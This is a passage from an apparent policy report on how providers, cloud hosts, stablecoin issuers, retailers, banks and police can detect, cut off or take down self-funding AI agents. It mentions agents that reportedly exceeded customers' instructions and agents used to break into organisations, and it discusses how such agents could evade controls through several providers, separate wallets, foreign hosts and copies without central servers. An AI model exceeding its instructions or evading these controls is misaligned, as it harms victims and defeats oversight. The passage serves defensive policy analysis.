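Model providers can see more of an agent's activity than hosts can, because the agent's program sends its instructions and recent history with every request. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users in an influence operation who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins to social networks. They also had it polish work reports that revealed the operation's security precautions.

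Providers ban accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic reports banning 1.1 million in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the next six months, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, in the first half of 2026. These totals cover many kinds of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so they give little idea of how many agents lost access.

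Some bans are mistakes. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, a blog post, cites 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, or about one reversal for every 850 bans. At the same rate, the 11.4 million bans in early 2026 would lead to about 13,400 reversals. The number of mistakes could be higher, since not everyone who loses an account will appeal. According to the post, an entire company can also lose access to Claude at once.

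Investigations of organised groups are much rarer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. The people behind them mostly added AI to methods they already used, so these cases show little about how well a provider would recognise an agent working alone.

A provider's ban covers only its own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may use different companies' models at different stages. Companies can partly make up for this limit by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud group that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI then passed further warning signs to other companies and the authorities. A useful warning about an agent would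 include something that stays the same when the agent opens a new account, such as the address it pays from.

Governments can also act through a model's provider. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it would impose export controls on the company's most advanced models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The controls applied to citizens of allied countries and to foreigners living in the United States, including many of Anthropic's own employees. A provider can therefore cut off access very quickly, but this cut-off affected a huge number of people who had done nothing wrong.

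A ban from one model can bankrupt an agent even if it finds another. In the podcast example, switching to a cheaper model turned a gain of $3 a job into a loss of 20 cents. An agent that depends on one of the strongest models may therefore go broke if the few companies selling such models all refuse to serve it.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. The rule would have covered free trials and foreign firms that resell American cloud services. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

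The department had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. His own January 2021 order behind the identity checks remained in force, but the department issued no final rule in 2025.

The identity checks would have been a serious obstacle for an ownerless agent. A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, and an ownerless agent could not answer truthfully. An operated agent could pass with its operator's documents, and the record would then help police or a cheated customer find the operator. But the rule would not have applied to independent hosts in other countries. Agents, and customers who disliked the checks, could have moved to those hosts, and American companies would have lost their business.

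Hosts can also monitor for unusual patterns of automated server purchases, as Qu and colleagues suggest. But many ordinary companies use software that rents extra servers whenever their websites get busy. Suppose a host has a million customers, of which 100 are self-funding agents, and its test flags 90% of the agents and 1% of the other customers. It would flag 90 agents and about 10,000 lawful customers. If the host closed every flagged account, more than 99% of the closures would be mistakes, so it would need a second check, which would add to the cost of screening.

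Qu and colleagues also propose "economic frictions" for fully automated customers. A refundable deposit would be one example. The agent in the earlier example needs 60 days to save $245 for a copy. If hosts also required a $500 deposit for each new server, it would need about six months. The deposit would cost an established company very little but would burden students and small businesses. Hosts that didn't require one would attract the agents.

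### Freezing an agent's money

A stablecoin's issuer can add an address to a blacklist in the program that runs the token. The tokens at that address then can't move until the issuer removes the address from the list. The issuer doesn't need the agent's keys or its host's cooperation to do this.

Issuers use this power often, but to very different extents. According to the compliance company AMLBot, Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2025. Circle froze about $109 million over the same period. Circle generally acts only when a court order or a legal duty such as sanctions requires it, while Tether also acts on police requests. Circle matters more for agents that buy through x402, because almost all x402 payments are in its token, USDC.

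Circle can act quickly when the law is clear, as it did after the Tornado Cash sanctions of August 2022, when it froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. Few victims of a small self-funding agent would pay a lawyer to get an order against a wallet that holds $245, one month of the agent's costs. The money from a business email fraud, which averages $135,000, would be worth the effort.

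Freezing a wallet works best when all copies of an agent share it, because they all lose their money at once. If each copy has its own wallet, the issuer has to freeze every one. Investigators can look for the addresses in the public records of transfers from parent agents to their copies.

Freezing tokens is useful because it doesn't require the holder's consent, but for the same reason it can harm lawful users. If a company keeps many customers' tokens at one address, all of them could be frozen because of one customer. Requiring a court order before a freeze protects holders more than accepting a phone call from the police, but it also gives a thief more time to move the tokens.

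### Why Amazon and JPMorgan block some agents

Meta launched Muse, an agent that can shop and book travel for its user, on 8 September 2026. Amazon first asked Meta to keep Muse off its website, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It blocked Muse about two weeks after the launch. People who try to use Muse on Amazon see a message that an unauthorised agent violates the company's terms of use (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*).

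Amazon complains more specifically that Muse doesn't identify itself as an AI agent while browsing. Meta replies that Muse has no access to passwords or payment methods and that the user approves every purchase. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, points out that these safeguards operate inside Muse, so Amazon can't check who is buying or whether that person agreed.

An agent with a customer's banking password may be able to do anything the customer can. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reports that JPMorgan refuses access when it detects an outside agent using a customer's login details, but supports "open banking", in which customers authorise a service to receive their data. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that some agents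 may have gone beyond their customers' instructions.

Citigroup and Bank of America have also restricted outside agents, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). The stockbroker Charles Schwab is blocking unauthorised agents and plans a controlled connection that would let others read balances and investment research but not transfer money. The German company Scalable Capital already lets customers trade through ChatGPT and Claude. Customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

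These blocks target agents that act for a customer. An ownerless agent has no customer's bank account to log in to, so JPMorgan's policy hardly affects it. Amazon's would matter if the agent tried to buy or sell goods there.

#### The Perplexity ruling

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under the main federal law against hacking. It wanted to keep out Perplexity's Comet browser, an agent that can shop for its user. A lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August 2026.

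Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. Comet sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

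A self-funding agent on a rented server, by contrast, contacts websites directly and may have no user. Ropes & Gray think such a design could lead to a different result. The court also treated the software as a tool, since the law applies only to persons, so a judge would still have to decide which person was using an agent with no owner. The ruling leaves websites free to enforce their terms of use and to block agents by technical means.

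### Identity schemes and the objections to them

Several companies are working on ways for agents to identify themselves. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing Poppy, a standard for how a personal agent identifies itself and gets its customer's permission. Proof, an identity-verification company, has introduced x401, which lets a website refuse a transaction until the agent shows that it represents a person whom Proof has checked against a government identity document and a biometric signature.

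Such schemes would let a self-funding agent keep trading if its operator had passed the check, which a block on all agents would not. An ownerless agent could pass only by cheating. The schemes would matter most if hosts and model providers required them, because an agent needs a server and a model but can do without most shops.

#### Privacy

An identity check on every purchase could create a record of what people read and buy. Someone paying a cent for a news article through x402 might have to show the same credentials as someone renting a hundred servers. People also have ordinary reasons not to identify their software. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that browsers, privacy tools and testing programs leave out identifying information every day.

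A seller may need to know only that a real person is responsible, not who it is. Allen and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove they know a secret without revealing it. An identity company could issue a credential based on this method, keep the person's name and disclose it only under a court order. The person responsible would have to trust that company, and a theft of its files would expose everyone's name at once. If nobody kept the name, the seller would know that a person existed, but a cheated customer still couldn't sue them. Limiting identity checks to server rentals and large payments would avoid much of the problem.

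#### Competition

Amazon has its own shopping assistant and earns revenue from advertisements that an outside agent might ignore. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps shops prepare for AI agents, said in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door" to online shopping. Banks also have a financial motive. American current accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some online banks and investment services pay between 3.3% and 5%. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move customers' savings to wherever interest rates are highest. The chief executive of Wells Fargo called this fear completely exaggerated, because customers can already move their money online.

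The Ninth Circuit took the competition argument seriously, writing that banning Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Civil-liberties groups had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

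The security problem is real even if companies also have a commercial motive for restricting agents. A bank would be careless to give agents its customers' full powers even if it had no savings to lose. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* suggests a compromise in which agents identify themselves and obey a store's policies, while stores offer clear agreements about the use of data. But Perplexity refused to label its agent because the label would have let Amazon block it. Developers will have little reason to identify their agents unless doing so gives the agents some right of access, such as a rule that a large marketplace must treat outside agents the same way as its own.

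### Botnet takedowns

Police have more experience with botnets than with self-funding agents, and botnets are also hard to remove completely. Emotet, a botnet that spread through infected email attachments, gave other criminals access to the computers it had taken over. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and used its update system to send the infected computers a file that removed Emotet that April.

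Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on computers TrickBot controlled. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, compared with the US Justice Department's figure of 1.6 million for roughly the nine months before the takedown. The two counts cover different lengths of time, but Emotet had clearly not regained its former size.

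Two operations in May 2025, against DanaBot and Lumma, had shorter-lived effects. Both programs stole passwords and other data, and their developers rented them to other criminals.

| Target | Date of operation | Machines infected | Time until return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | 1.6 million, April 2020 to January 2021 | About ten months |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | More than 300,000 since 2018 | About six months |
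| Lumma | May 2025 | About 394,000 in two months | A few weeks |

The figures for infected machines come from the Justice Department and, for Lumma, from Microsoft. The security company Zscaler reported that DanaBot had returned, and Trend Micro reported the same of Lumma. Even a pause of a few months spares many people from theft, but a takedown usually has to be repeated if the people behind a botnet are still free and have kept their code.

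An agent with an operator could return in the same way. After a complete takedown of an ownerless agent, nobody would be waiting to restart it, though someone else could release the code again. But a complete takedown would be harder. Emotet's infected machines all accepted updates from servers that the police could seize, while independent copies of an agent might have no such servers. EternalSeedBox in its present form is vulnerable in the same way as Emotet, because its nodes install whatever its code repository contains.

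### Fewer agents or none

Qu and colleagues think controls can make such agents rarer but not eliminate them, because an agent can run on several companies' machines in several countries and pay from its own wallet instead of depending on one sponsor. Large police operations against botnets support this view, since they cut the numbers but did not eliminate the programs.

A small number of agents can die out by chance or go broke even if nobody finds them all. Controls can also reduce their income, and an agent that loses access to the best models and most of its customers may never break even. Strict controls could therefore reduce self-funding agents to a series of short-lived attempts, but Qu and colleagues seem right that controls could not prevent somebody from trying again.

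Another argument against blocking agents is that it can encourage developers to make them more independent. An agent that relies on one platform loses its income when that platform suspends its account, so its developer has a commercial reason to spread it across several. This is a real drawback of bans, but a court can reach a developer who still collects the profit, and the threat of liability gives that developer a reason not to make the agent more independent.

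Whether making such agents rare is enough depends on how much harm each one can do. If the harm is spam or worthless job applications, removing 99% of the agents removes about 99% of it. If the harm is a disaster that a single agent could cause, the remaining risk depends on how likely each agent is to cause one. Suppose each agent has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With 1,000 agents, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, and cutting the number to ten reduces it to 1%. If each agent's chance is one in ten, the chance of at least one disaster is still 65% with ten agents.

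Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Hong reports the Cloud Security Alliance's account of a recent criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit-card records from two of them. The campaign apparently needed only those three agents, though they did not have to support themselves.

Better models would make each agent more dangerous, so a number of agents that is tolerable now might not be in a few years. Securing the systems that agents attack works however many agents there are. A company that fixes a weakness in its servers is protected against any agent or human criminal that would have used it.
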